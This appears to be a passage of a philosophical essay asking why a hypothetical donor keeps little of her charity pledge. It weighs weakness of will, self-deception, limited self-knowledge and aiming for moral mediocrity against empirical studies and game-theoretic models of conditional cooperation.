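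Strengthening people's intentions changes what they do, but by less than one might hope. The two figures are averages on different scales, and some treatments may have changed behaviour by another route, so we can't conclude that about half of all intentions fail. Later work doesn't suggest that the gap has closed. In their review, *The Intention-Behavior Gap*, Sheeran and Webb conclude that changing people's intentions doesn't guarantee a change in their behaviour, and say that statistical simulations support this.

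Much of this research is about health. Sheeran, Maki and colleagues gathered 193 experimental tests in that field alone for *The impact of changing attitudes, norms, and self-efficacy on health-related intentions*, though these tests intervened a step before intentions, by changing people's attitudes, their sense of what others expect, or their confidence that they could do something. The focus on health helps the case for failure, because a man who resolves to exercise and stays on the sofa isn't exploiting anybody and mainly harms himself. If people fail to carry out plans that would benefit themselves, we don't need a special theory to explain why they also fail to carry out plans that would benefit others.

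But this evidence doesn't show that Marta's case is the same. Researchers measure intentions by asking about them, and someone who has just heard a persuasive talk on exercise may overstate how much they intend to do. Part of the gap would then be between what people say they intend and what they do intend, which is what a sceptic suspects in Marta's case.

### Promises to give later

Studies of unkept promises to charity come closer to Marta's situation. In November 2016, volunteers for the Danish Refugee Council collected donations door to door in three parts of Copenhagen. Fosgaard and Soetevent (2018), in *Promises Undone*, analysed the records of nearly 7,000 visits. Somebody was home at 3,197 of them, and about three-quarters of these households gave or promised something. Most gave cash, but 327 promised to donate later by phone. Between 94 and 116 did, so about two-thirds of the promised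 donations never arrived.

The volunteers also tried to make these promises firmer. By random assignment, some asked people who wanted to pay later how much they would send, and others asked the same question, wrote the answer on a flyer, signed it and handed it over. Follow-through was 23% when the volunteer asked for no figure, 29% when people only said one, and 36% when the volunteer also wrote it down. Even the difference between 23% and 36% could be due to chance (p = 0.084), and the average amount received from people who had promised to pay later did not differ significantly between the groups.

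About 45% of the people whom volunteers asked to name a figure refused, and they later donated less than those who agreed. Those who named one promised an average of 85 kroner when they only had to say it, but 57 when the volunteer wrote it down. Refusal rates were almost the same in the two groups, so the gap probably didn't arise just because the written version discouraged the most generous people from answering. It seems more likely that some people promise more when they expect to be able to get out of it. This counts against the failure reading, because someone who fully meant to send 85 kroner would have little reason to mind seeing it in writing.

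In *I'll pay later!* (2022), a University of Copenhagen press release about the study, Fosgaard suggests that people give partly because saying no is unpleasant, and that this pressure disappears when the volunteer leaves. He acknowledges that some may just forget, while others may show "motivated oversight", which lets them avoid both refusing and paying.

The timing of the payments is evidence against ordinary procrastination. Of all the phone donations, including those people had promised for later, only five arrived after the day of the visit, and a seven-day deadline made no noticeable difference. Procrastinators should pay just before a deadline, but Aarhus University's *Longer deadlines make people donate more money* describes a study by Mette Trier Damgaard and Christina Gravert in which deadlines themselves had no effect. People in Copenhagen mostly paid at once or not at all. We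 would expect this of people who never meant to pay, but also of people who put the flyer aside and forgot about it.

In *Time inconsistent charitable giving*, Andreoni and Serra-Garcia (2021) asked laboratory participants to give $5 of their fee to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to people in poverty. The share who agreed was 31% when the gift would come out of that day's fee and 45% when it would come out of their fee for a second session a week later, even though they couldn't change their minds in between.

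People who refuse to give today may agree to give next week. Andreoni and Serra-Garcia offer another explanation for this than weak will, though the behavior resembles the familiar pattern of being more virtuous about next week than about today. Suppose, with invented numbers, that giving $5 brings someone $3.75 worth of satisfaction and that looking generous is worth another $1. If she has to pay today, she gains $4.75 and loses $5, so she refuses. If she can agree today and pay next week, she looks generous both when she agrees and when she pays, and the second occasion adds, say, 50 cents. She now gains $5.25, so she agrees. If somebody asks her again next week, she can refuse, having already enjoyed the credit for agreeing. *Time-Inconsistent Charitable Giving* (Andreoni and Serra-Garcia, 2016), an earlier version of the work, attributes this to "social-control" over the timing of the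 request and the gift, not to a lack of self-control.

In their second experiment, participants said in the first week whether they would give $5 in the second week, then answered again in the second week. A random draw decided which answer counted. Participants could set the odds in advance, giving their first answer a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of counting. They could choose 90% to bind themselves to that answer, or 10% to keep their options open.

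Of the 163 people who completed both sessions, 25% said yes both times and 38% said no both times. Another 23% agreed in advance and then declined. If these people wanted to give and knew they would be tempted to back out, they should have chosen to bind themselves. Only about a fifth of them did, while nearly two-thirds chose to keep their options open. Among people who agreed in advance, those who bound themselves were more likely to agree again in the second week.

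This is the best evidence against reading unkept pledges as failures, but it isn't conclusive. Someone who doesn't foresee temptation has no reason to commit herself in advance, and Andreoni and Serra-Garcia concede that a model of such people could explain some of their results. Some participants may also have misunderstood the choice of odds.

A third experiment varied how much other participants learned about each person's choices. When the researchers told about 20 others only each person's first answer, people were 14 percentage points less likely to give in the second week than when only the experimenter knew. When the others also heard what odds each person had chosen, the share who agreed in advance was 15 points higher. Both results fit the idea that people were seeking credit. But giving in the second week did not increase when the others heard the second answer as well, although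 the model predicted that it would.

So social credit affects when people promise and when they pay, but they may care about other things too. A person who is impure in Kant's sense would also respond to an audience, and the quarter of participants who said yes both times showed at least some sign of wanting to give.

### Why lapses tend to favour the person who lapses

Marta's lapses all leave her better off. If she were simply bad at carrying out her plans, one might expect her to err in both directions, yet she has never sent the charity $2,700 too much. A sceptic will say that lapses which always benefit the person making them aren't mistakes.

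Defenders of the failure reading can answer that temptation is biased rather than random, because people are tempted by things they would enjoy, especially when those things are close. In *Give More Tomorrow*, a study of people who already gave to charity every month, Anna Breman considers donors who give extra weight to the present. If a gift costs them something now and its benefits come later, such donors will give less than they would have chosen in advance. Inattention is biased too, because Marta's money stays in her account until she acts, so forgetting can make her give too little but not too much.

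The sceptic also overstates the pattern. In Andreoni and Serra-Garcia's second experiment, 14% of participants refused in advance to give and then agreed when the time came, making up more than a third of those who changed their answer. In an earlier version of the paper, Andreoni and Serra-Garcia describe such people as tempted to give. Some lapses therefore go against the person's own interest, though the stakes were only $5 and we can't assume the same would happen with someone who owes $2,700.

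These replies show that the failure reading can explain the direction of Marta's lapses, but self-deception explains it equally well. To tell the two apart, we need situations in which their predictions differ.

Suppose Marta has a standing order to the charity, which pays out until she stops it, and she means to cancel it in December when her pledge ends. If she is merely forgetful, she will sometimes go on paying into January or February. If she always remembers to cancel payments but never remembers to start them, forgetfulness is a poor explanation for the payments she fails to start.

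Another comparison is with a plan that benefits only her, such as saving for her pension. If Marta also misses about half the pension payments she means to make, she is probably bad at giving up money now for a later benefit, whoever receives it. If she has never missed one, her trouble with the charity needs a different explanation, which may be that she cares more about her own old age than about strangers. That would suggest she cares about strangers less than giving 5% of her income would imply, though she may still care about them.

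The standing order suggested earlier is a better test of Marta's values if she makes the choice in private and already knows her own record. Refusing it in January proves little, because she may sincerely expect to pay without it. By July she has missed most of her payments and can no longer assume that next month will be different. If she then sets up the order without telling anyone, or at least makes an if-then plan such as "when my salary arrives, I will send the $250", it is hard to see what she gains except keeping her promise. If she can afford the money and still finds a reason to wait, weak willpower is probably not the only cause.

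## The case that people cannot read themselves, or be read, well enough

Marta may keep finding reasons to wait because she doesn't know what is stopping her, whereas a weak-willed person usually knows what tempts her. On the interpretability reading, she endorses the pledge and would keep it if she could see that she gives only when a colleague comes round collecting. She blames an expensive year instead, so in July she cancels her gym membership to free up $60 a month. The charity still gets nothing, because money was never the obstacle. If she had known what moves her, she could have asked the colleague to come round every payday.

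Her friends can't see what moves her either. One of them would give $3,000 if he were sure that she would too, but he can't tell whether she will, so he keeps his money. The gears to ascension's phrase "self-and-other-interpretable" covers both problems.

"Interpretable" comes from machine learning, where it describes a model if researchers can work out how it arrives at its outputs. They can trace what its artificial neurons do, or they can ask it, which, as *Self-Interpretability* (2025) points out, is how people usually find out about each other's motives. Asking helps only if the person or model being asked knows the answer.

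### Knowing why one acted

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position could have affected their choice, nearly everyone said no.

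Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own choices the way they would explain a stranger's, by working out what would plausibly cause such a choice. In another of their experiments, students read a scene from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Removing a passage about the baby's filthy crib from some versions made no detectable difference to how moving readers found the scene. Yet 86% of those who had read the passage said it had added to the effect, and students who hadn't read it predicted almost exactly what the others reported. We would expect the two groups' answers to differ if the first had been looking inward while the second was guessing.

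People may also fail to notice that their opinions have changed. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Goethals and Reckman in which high school students discussed the busing of schoolchildren for racial integration with someone the researchers had planted to argue against them. Most of those who had favoured busing came to oppose it. When the researchers asked them to recall their original view, they remembered always having opposed it, although they knew the researchers had their earlier answers. On Richard Holton's account of temptation, Marta's judgement shifts on payday and shifts back the following week. If, like the students, she doesn't notice the shift, she has no reason to distrust what she thinks on payday.

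The evidence closest to Marta's case comes from Bibb Latané and John Darley, who found in many experiments that people are less likely to help someone in distress when there are other witnesses. They asked participants, both tactfully and bluntly, whether the others had influenced them, and participants always said no. If people can overlook the effect of a roomful of witnesses, Marta can overlook the effect of one colleague with a collection tin. But participants might not have wanted to admit that something so trivial kept them from helping. Nisbett and Wilson raise this possibility themselves, and it is one reason they turned to topics like stockings, where people had little pride at stake.

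Their own experiments have weaknesses too. The researchers chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they were no better than the participants at guessing what would matter. Some participants may also have denied the effect of position because they feared looking silly.

A 2025 article, *Telling Just What We Know*, makes the more basic objection that introspection is supposed to reveal how a person decides, whereas the position of the stockings is a cause of the decision and not part of the deciding. A shopper may report correctly that one pair felt finer without knowing that it felt finer because she handled it last. Marta may likewise be right that she gave because she pictured a flooded street, and wrong only about what made her picture it. She would then know something about why she gave, but not what she needs to know to keep her pledge, which is that she gives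 when the colleague turns up.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks the problem is general. In *How we know our own minds*, Carruthers (2009) argues that people learn about their own attitudes using the same abilities they use to read other minds. In a later book, quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Opacity of Mind*, he writes that our access to our own minds "is no different in principle" from our access to other people's. We have more evidence about ourselves, such as inner speech and mental images, but we still have to interpret it. When Marta silently says "I really ought to send the money", she takes this as a sign that she cares, just as a friend would if she said it aloud. But the words sound the same in her head whether she means them or is only repeating them, like Aristotle's drunk man reciting verses. If Carruthers is right, she could misread herself even if she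 had no wish to look good.

The best evidence that people do understand their choices comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes, or pairs of films, described by nine attributes, such as a home's size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards they reported how much they had cared about each attribute. The researchers compared these reports with the weight they estimated each person had given each attribute, based on the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes.

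About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without such people, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

Morris and colleagues also tested whether outsiders could estimate a participant's weights as well as the participant could. They showed each of several hundred observers all of one participant's choices and paid them for accurate estimates. The observers' correlations averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, so participants knew something about themselves that the observers couldn't see. Carruthers could reply that participants had heard their own inner remarks about cramped kitchens and the observers hadn't. Either way, participants often got the answer right, which is what Marta needs.

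But the participants had an easier task than Marta. The researchers had told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and had laid out the attributes in a table. Marta has no table that lists "my colleague is watching" next to "people need food". Morris and colleagues warn that people may be less aware of less explicit influences, and that in social choices they may prefer not to know their biases, or not to reveal them. Participants' accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and questionnaires about how introspective they considered themselves did not predict it, so Marta's confidence that she knows herself is poor evidence that she does.

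A student thesis on food choice found much less evidence of self-knowledge. Farber (2026) asked 471 people to rank nine attributes of food, and only 12.9% ranked first the attribute that mattered most in their choices. Guessing would give about 11%. However, participants made only 27 choices each, while Morris and colleagues used 100 because their simulations showed that accurate estimates of a person's weights required a large number. Some of Farber's participants may have known what mattered to them better than their few choices could show.

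### Predicting what one will do

Marta could be wrong about why she gives and still know roughly how much she will give next year. When people say they are more generous than their peers, they could be too cynical about others or too charitable about themselves. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, set out to discover which. Dunning (2013), in *The paradox of knowing*, gives these figures for students' predictions and what students then did:

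| | Predicted for themselves | Predicted for others | Actually did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a daffodil for a cancer charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Vote in a presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Students were too optimistic about themselves by 23 to 40 percentage points, and about others by at most 13.

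Too many people say they will vote, and Dunning reports that people are also barely better than others at predicting whether they in particular will. In one study, people's predictions about their own voting had a correlation of 0.51 with their behaviour, compared with 0.48 for predictions by a peer who knew five facts about their view of the election.

Dunning thinks people give too much weight to their own intentions, while recognising that circumstances constrain everybody else. In one experiment, students imagined a research assistant spilling a box of jigsaw pieces. They put their own chance of helping at about 90%, whether alone or in a group of three, but predicted that being in a group would reduce other students' rate of helping from 72% to 50%. The actual rate fell from 50% to 23%. These students expected bystanders to affect other people but not themselves. Latané and Darley's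 observers had denied that bystanders would affect anybody, perhaps because the effect was not yet widely known.

On this account, Marta would have predicted her year better by ignoring her good intentions and asking what people who make such promises usually do. For example, most of the Copenhagen households that promised to donate later never did.

People can also underrate themselves. Teper, Inzlicht and Page-Gould (2011), in *Are We More Moral Than We Think?*, gave students 15 tedious sums and offered $5 for getting at least 10 right. The researchers told them that a software fault would reveal the answer if they pressed the space bar, and the students believed nobody would know if they did. They looked at 0.96 answers on average. Other students, who went through the same sums and said whether they would look, predicted an average of 4.82.

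The experiment was small, with 67 participants in three groups. One group had no chance to cheat, so the comparison rests on about 39 people. In a footnote, the researchers say the difference remains significant without several participants they had to drop from other analyses, but the statistics printed there are not significant, which may be a misprint. A larger pilot study found a difference of almost the same size. People again predicted more cheating in a later experiment by Teper, Tullett and colleagues, in *Perceptions of Affect Shape the Gap Between Moral Behaviors and Moral Forecasts*.

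In the 2011 study, Teper and colleagues recorded the students' heart activity and skin conductance, and found stronger reactions in those who could actually cheat than in those who only imagined being able to. They suggest that people don't foresee how strongly they will feel in a real situation. Guilt may stop someone from cheating, but in other situations a feeling such as embarrassment or fear might stop them from doing good.

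People may also underestimate how often they will do nothing. Buying a daffodil, going to vote and pressing the space bar to cheat all required people to act, and they did each less often than they had predicted. This can't explain the prisoner's dilemma, where betraying takes no less effort than cooperating. Still, a bias towards flattering oneself would not lead people to overestimate how much they will cheat, so some errors of self-prediction must have another source.

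### How well others would need to read us

Marta's friend would match her gift if he could tell that she was going to pay. The philosopher David Gauthier asked how accurately people must judge each other's intentions before they benefit from being cooperative. McClennen reports in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (published online in 2009) that Gauthier concluded that, under certain conditions, it is rational to be disposed to follow a fair cooperative scheme, even when another action would serve one's interests better.

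Suppose people meet in pairs. Some are conditional cooperators, who cooperate only with those they recognise as conditional cooperators, and the rest always defect. Someone who exploits a cooperator gets 1 and the victim gets 0. Two people who cooperate get *c* each, and two who defect get *u* each, where *u* is less than *c* and both lie between 0 and 1. Three more quantities matter:

- *p* is the chance that two conditional cooperators recognise each other.
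- *q* is the chance that a defector fools a conditional cooperator.
- *r* is the share of conditional cooperators in the population.

A conditional cooperator starts from *u*, which she gets whenever both sides defect. With probability *rp* she meets another conditional cooperator and they recognise each other, so she gains *c* − *u*. With probability (1 − *r*)*q* she meets a defector who fools her, and she loses *u*. On average she gets:

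*u* + *rp*(*c* − *u*) − (1 − *r*)*qu*

A defector also starts from *u*. With probability *rq* he meets a conditional cooperator and fools her, which gains him 1 − *u*. On average he gets:

*u* + *rq*(1 − *u*)

The conditional cooperator does better if her total is larger. Subtracting *u* from both sides and dividing by *rq*(*c* − *u*) gives the condition:

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u*)/(*c* − *u*) + (1 − *r*)*u*/(*r*(*c* − *u*))

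The first term on the right compares what a defector gains from exploiting someone with what cooperators gain from each other. The second reflects the losses to defectors and grows as conditional cooperators become rarer.

With *u* = 1/3, *c* = 2/3 and half the population cooperating conditionally, the right-hand side is 2 + 1 = 3. Conditional cooperators therefore have to be more than three times as likely to recognise each other as to fall for a defector. If they recognise each other 80% of the time and fall for 20% of defectors, their average payoff is 0.43 and defectors' is 0.40. If the figures are 60% and 30%, their average is 0.38 and defectors' is 0.43. The threshold falls towards 2 as the proportion of conditional cooperators approaches 100%. It rises to 11 if the proportion is only 10%, so a few conditional cooperators among many defectors would have to be excellent judges of character.

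Epley and Dunning's students predicted the rate of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma almost perfectly, but this shows only that they had a good idea of *r*. To get a high *p*/*q*, they would have to know which individuals would cooperate.

The voting study gives a rough idea of how well people can do this. If half of a group votes, and mistakes in both directions are equally common, a correlation of 0.48 means judging about 74% of people correctly. Suppose people recognise conditional cooperators equally well. Two conditional cooperators would then recognise each other about 55% of the time, if their judgements are independent, and a defector would fool one of them 26% of the time. That makes *p*/*q* about 2.1, which is enough only if at least nine people in ten are conditional cooperators.

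Friends know far more than five facts about each other, so they may do better than this. Dunning notes that roommates and parents predict how long a student's romance will last better than the student does. But defectors, unlike voters, have a reason to disguise themselves. If Robert Trivers is right about self-deception, some defectors will also sincerely believe they are cooperative, which will make them harder to spot and raise *q*. The self-deception reading would then help explain why people are so hard to read.

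### Programs that can read each other's code

Computer programs can remove the uncertainty altogether. In the 2004 paper "Program Equilibrium", the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz considered players who each submit a program to play a prisoner's dilemma for them. Each program can read both texts. Suppose one player submits this program: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect." If the other player submits the same text, both cooperate. Neither can gain by submitting something else, because the opponent's program would then defect. With the payoffs above, a player who switched would get at most 1/3 instead of 2/3. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma played once, self-interested players would both defect.

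A single extra space in the text stops this program from cooperating. "Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma", a 2014 paper by Mihály Bárász and colleagues, avoids this problem with a program called FairBot. FairBot looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, rather than each waiting forever for the other, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. The theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S.

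If there were a proof that both FairBots cooperate, each would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The proof system can establish this from their code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both cooperate. Each FairBot finds that proof and cooperates. The two programs can be written quite differently, as long as both follow the same rule, and no opponent can exploit FairBot if the system proves only true statements.

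The 2024 reply cites this work in expressing hope for a better "OSGT moral equilibrium". OSGT is open-source game theory, the study of players who can read each other's code. Programs with readable code can cooperate more, and the hope is that people could too if their inner and outer behaviour matched more closely. Self-knowledge also matters, because to prove that its opponent will cooperate, FairBot has to reason about what the opponent can prove about FairBot. A program with an inaccurate model of its own code could get the answer wrong.

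The reply also takes what the gears to ascension calls a "sort of FDT-ish perspective", referring to functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed as an alternative to causal decision theory. Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the action with the best effects, treating whatever the action can't influence as fixed. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of herself in another room, Marta can't influence the copy, so she should defect. The copy reasons identically, and both get 1/3. Under functional decision theory, she should choose as if she were settling the result of the reasoning they share. If that reasoning leads to cooperation, both get 2/3, so she cooperates.

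The gears to ascension extends this to people who merely think alike, arguing that someone who considers becoming more cooperative is considering a change in everyone who would have a similar thought. A person who wants to cooperate can then answer the charge that it is only rational to calculate her own direct gain. But the argument requires a good deal of similarity. Suppose the other person's choice matches Marta's with probability *s* because they reason in the same way, and otherwise doesn't depend on hers. By cooperating, she gains 1/3 in the first case, since both get 2/3 instead of 1/3, and loses 1/3 in the second, whatever the other person does. So she should cooperate only if *s* is more than a half.

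It is hard to know how large *s* is for two people. Finding that people often make the same choice isn't enough to establish it. If 61% of people cooperate, as in the experiment above, two strangers whose decisions are unrelated will still make the same choice 52% of the time. Marta and another donor may also both give because they grew up in the same church, even if her decision today settles nothing about the other donor's.

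The argument is stronger when applied to Marta's own decisions from month to month, because she makes roughly the same decision every payday, in roughly the same way. If she sees that the reasoning she uses to excuse herself this month will lead her to excuse herself every month, she is choosing between giving $3,000 this year and giving nothing, and one weekend at the coast looks less important. This only works if she is right about what determines whether she gives. If she gives whenever her colleague comes round and never otherwise, her payday reasoning affects her giving much less than she thinks.

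### People as programs

The results about programs depend on three things that people lack. First, a program that reads its opponent's code sees exactly what will run, whereas Marta's friends have only her account of herself, which may be mistaken or dishonest. Second, a program can't be rewritten after its opponent has read it. Marta can sign a pledge in January and change her mind in March, so her friends would need to know how her intentions will change as well as what they are now. Third, the programs rely on proof, which leaves no room for error, while people have to act on impressions. Gauthier's condition is the better guide to human beings because it allows for mistakes.

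People can come closer to programs by having something else carry out their decisions. For example, Marta can show her friend a standing order, although she can still cancel it the next day. Contracts, public accounts and other kinds of transparency work similarly.

But being easy to read doesn't make a person kinder, and it can hurt someone who is already kind. Bárász and colleagues describe another program, PrudentBot, that cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself but exploits a program that cooperates with everyone. Open code protects those who cooperate only if others do. The gears to ascension describes the real self as one that "Actually Cooperates Because I Care". Such a person may want to help whether or not she gets anything back, and a defector who could see this would take advantage of her.

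Like the model of Marta and Ines, the theory applies only indirectly to the strangers her donations would reach, since they can't refuse to cooperate with her. It explains well why she might let down a business partner she can't convince, but it is less useful for explaining why she lets down people who never had a chance to demand anything.

### Errors that flatter

If Marta simply can't see her own motives, she should sometimes underrate her generosity. Yet she always thinks she cares more and will give more than her record suggests. Self-deception explains why her errors flatter her, which poor self-knowledge alone does not.

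People can overrate themselves without wishing to be flattered. Moore and Small (2007) found that people think they are above average at easy tasks and below average at difficult ones. People know more about their own performance than about other people's, so someone who gets nearly everything right on an easy test assumes that others did less well, and someone who fails a hard one assumes that others did better. Accurate information about others reduces the error, while accurate information about oneself makes it worse. If everyday decency is easy for most people, then most people may think they are more decent than average without being vain. This explains how people compare themselves with others, but not why 83% of students expected to buy a daffodil and 43% did.

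Dunning's explanation fits those figures better. People can observe their own intentions, and most have good ones, so anyone who relies too heavily on intentions will make flattering predictions. People make the same mistake when they have less to gain from looking good. In another experiment Dunning describes, people thought that a service that gave savings tips and monitored their spending would make almost no difference to whether they kept to a monthly budget, because they intended to save anyway. Yet those the researchers assigned to the service were roughly 11% more likely to meet their goals. People who turned it down might preserve a flattering view of their self-discipline, but they would mainly harm themselves.

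There is also direct evidence that motives distort self-assessment. In three experiments reported in *A New Look at Motivated Inference*, Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman (1995) found that people tended to define success in ways that suited themselves when their self-esteem was under pressure, but not otherwise. If they were merely ignorant, the pressure should have made no difference. So people make some flattering mistakes because they rely on the wrong evidence and others because they want to think well of themselves, and Marta could easily be making both.

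A study of children at a summer school in Mallorca also suggests that people's errors in predicting their own generosity are not inevitable. The children predicted how many sweets they would give to others, and a week later they were asked to give. According to Dunning, children from more individualist countries, such as Britain, gave many fewer than they had predicted, whereas those from more collectivist countries, such as Spain, on average gave as many as they had predicted. Both groups predicted their peers' giving accurately. He attributes the difference to how strongly each culture emphasises individual agency, though the British children may also have had more reason to want to stand out.

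Poor self-knowledge can explain why Marta misjudges her motives or wrongly predicts how much she will give next year, but it is a weak explanation for a mistake about the $300, which she can look up in her bank records.

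## Aiming lower than one says, and values still being acquired

If most of Marta's colleagues also gave about $300, she may have given what she was aiming to give. Schwitzgebel (2018), in *Aiming for Moral Mediocrity*, argues that most people try to be about as good as those they regard as their peers. They notice how others behave and adjust towards the middle. On this view, Marta cares about strangers to an ordinary degree and her willpower did not fail, but her 5% pledge misstated what she was aiming to give.

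### Doing what others do

Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested signs at Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona, where visitors were stealing about a ton of wood a month. On paths where a sign asked people not to remove wood, 1.7% of visitors took some. Where the sign said that many past visitors had taken wood, 8.0% did. The usual rate was probably between 1% and 4%, so a sign meant to discourage theft may have increased it. Schwitzgebel also cites studies in which households cut their energy use when they learned they used more than their neighbours, and may have raised it when they learned they used less. The increase would be more telling, because people with a fixed standard have no reason to use more energy just because their neighbours do.

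Economists study a related pattern with public-goods games. Suppose four players have $10 each and can put any amount of it into a pot, which the experimenter multiplies by 1.6 and divides equally among them. If everyone puts in everything, each ends up with $16. If only one player does and the others put in nothing, she ends up with $4 and the others with $14 each. In a 2001 experiment, Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr found that many people contribute only if others do. These people may value the common good but refuse to be exploited, and they might put in everything if they were sure the others would, so their behavior doesn't show that they are aiming for mediocrity.

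Fear of exploitation can't explain selfish choices in a dictator game, where one participant receives money and decides whether to share it with someone who has none. Cristina Bicchieri and Erte Xiao found that between about 50% and about 70% of choices were selfish, depending on what they told people about earlier participants.

Schwitzgebel admits that these results do not establish his thesis. Even with the least effective sign, 92% of visitors took no wood, and most participants in the dictator game may have chosen as they would have anyway. Some people may also have changed their minds about what was right. If nearly everyone keeps the money, a participant might conclude that this is how people play the game, and she would then be meeting her revised standard.

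The evidence that people drift down towards the middle after behaving well is weaker. Nina Mazar and Chen-Bo Zhong found that participants who shopped in an online store stocked mainly with environmentally friendly products then gave less in a dictator game and were more willing to lie for money. Two reviews that pooled studies of this "moral licensing" found an overall effect, but Schwitzgebel points out signs that journals may have favoured positive results. A replication of another well-known licensing experiment found an effect of only 0.1 points on a 7-point scale, and some studies have found the opposite, that remembering a good deed makes people behave better.

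Jessie Sun and Geoffrey Goodwin (2020) asked more directly about people's aims. People wanted to improve moral traits, such as honesty and compassion, less than traits with little to do with morality, such as anxiety. This fits low moral ambition, but a weaker desire can still be strong. Marta could badly want to be more generous and want even more to stop lying awake worrying.

### What ethics professors do

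If people aim to match their peers morally, learning that a common practice is wrong should change their opinions more than their conduct. Schwitzgebel imagines Max, an ethics professor who tells his students he is convinced that eating meat is wrong, answers their objections, then goes to the cafeteria and eats a cheeseburger. The people around Max are eating meat too, so although he now thinks less of everyone, including himself, he is still about as good as they are.

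Real ethics professors have given researchers a way to test this. For *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2011), a manuscript that they published in 2014, the two philosophers surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments, at universities in five American states. They asked first for moral opinions and then about conduct: paying dues to an academic society, voting, keeping in touch with one's mother, eating meat, donating organs and blood, answering students' emails, giving to charity and answering the survey honestly. On none of these did ethicists behave significantly better than both other groups, although they held stricter views on several. The results on meat and charity were:

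| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Said they never ate it | 27% | 20% | 13% |
| Share of income a typical professor should give to charity | 5.9% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Share of income they said they gave | 3.7% | 2.6% | 3.6% |

(The charity figures are averages that leave out anyone who answered zero.)

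Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating meat, but the difference in how many had eaten it at their last evening meal was small enough to be due to chance. Ethicists' opinions may still influence what they eat about as much as anyone else's do. Among professors outside philosophy, 23% of those who thought eating meat was bad had eaten it at that meal, compared with 51% of the rest. If the same two percentages applied to ethicists, about 34% of them would have eaten meat, which is close to the actual 37%. A survey of this size could easily miss an effect that small. Ethicists were also twice as likely as professors outside philosophy to say they never ate mammals.

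The charity figures support Schwitzgebel better. Ethicists set a higher standard for a typical professor than people outside philosophy did, but reported giving almost the same as those people. They reported giving a little under two-thirds of what they recommended, while Marta gave a tenth of what she pledged.

The professors were reporting their own conduct, which may have been worse than they said. Schwitzgebel and Rust sent them up to three emails that appeared to come from students. Of the 122 professors who claimed to answer every student's email and received all three, only 31% answered all of them. Some later said they had taken "student" to mean a student whose name they recognised. Ethicists answered at about the same rate as the other professors.

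The results also have possible explanations besides mediocrity. Moral philosophy might not affect conduct at all, or ethicists might think mainly about abstract problems that rarely come up in their own lives. People who find decency difficult may also be drawn to ethics, and studying it may bring them up to the average. A survey at a single point in time can't distinguish between these explanations.

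Schoenegger and Wagner (2019), in *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, repeated the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists again behaved no better on the vast majority of issues, but this time they held stricter views on eating meat and ate less of it. According to Sneddon (2020), philosophers of all kinds were more likely than other professors to think that people should be vegetarian, but ethicists were more likely to be vegetarian themselves than either other philosophers or professors in other fields.

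Schwitzgebel could say that these ethicists were matching other ethicists, many of whom are vegetarian. He also suggests that professors who give up meat might allow themselves to behave worse in other ways, such as ignoring more emails. Either explanation could be true, but if defenders can choose the peer group after seeing the result, or assume some lapse that nobody measured, no result could count against the theory. A test of the theory needs to identify people's peers in advance.

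### Marta's target

Marta's peers are easy to identify, because she works with them. Suppose she is sure that nobody will ever find out what she gives. If she is aiming for the middle, she will give more after learning that her colleagues gave an average of $900 each, and less after learning that they gave $100. The drop would be hard for the failure reading to explain, because someone who means to give $3,000 and keeps giving in to temptation has no reason to cut back when others turn out to be stingy. A wish for credit wouldn't explain either change, since nobody will know what she gave.

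This also suggests another reason she gives when a colleague comes round collecting. She may give because she can see from his envelope that other people are giving, rather than because he is watching her. If so, a list of their donations left on her desk might work just as well.

Marta might say it is unfair to expect more of her than of everyone else. Schwitzgebel replies that some rules become optional when most people ignore them, but others don't. An insurance worker who turns down someone's claim on flimsy grounds does wrong even if most of her colleagues would have done the same. The excuse is especially weak for Marta. Her $3,000 would do as much good abroad whatever her colleagues gave, and they aren't exploiting her by giving less, as they would be in a public-goods game. She also made a promise, which still binds her however little others give.

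### Why people say they aim higher

If Marta was aiming for 0.5%, it is odd that she pledged 5%. It is also odd that people who aim to be morally average tend to think they are better than average, since they could then behave worse, with less effort, and still meet their aim.

Schwitzgebel accepts that most people would sincerely say they aim somewhat above the middle. At a conference dinner, a famous ethicist described himself to Schwitzgebel as aiming for a moral B+, though he later denied that this was his view. But Schwitzgebel thinks we should judge people's aims by how they respond to their results. Students who are aiming for a B+ will work harder after a C+ and ease off after an A. If they are disappointed by the C+ but do nothing about it, they were only hoping for a B+. By this test, Marta was only hoping to give 5%, because she saw how little she was giving and didn't give more.

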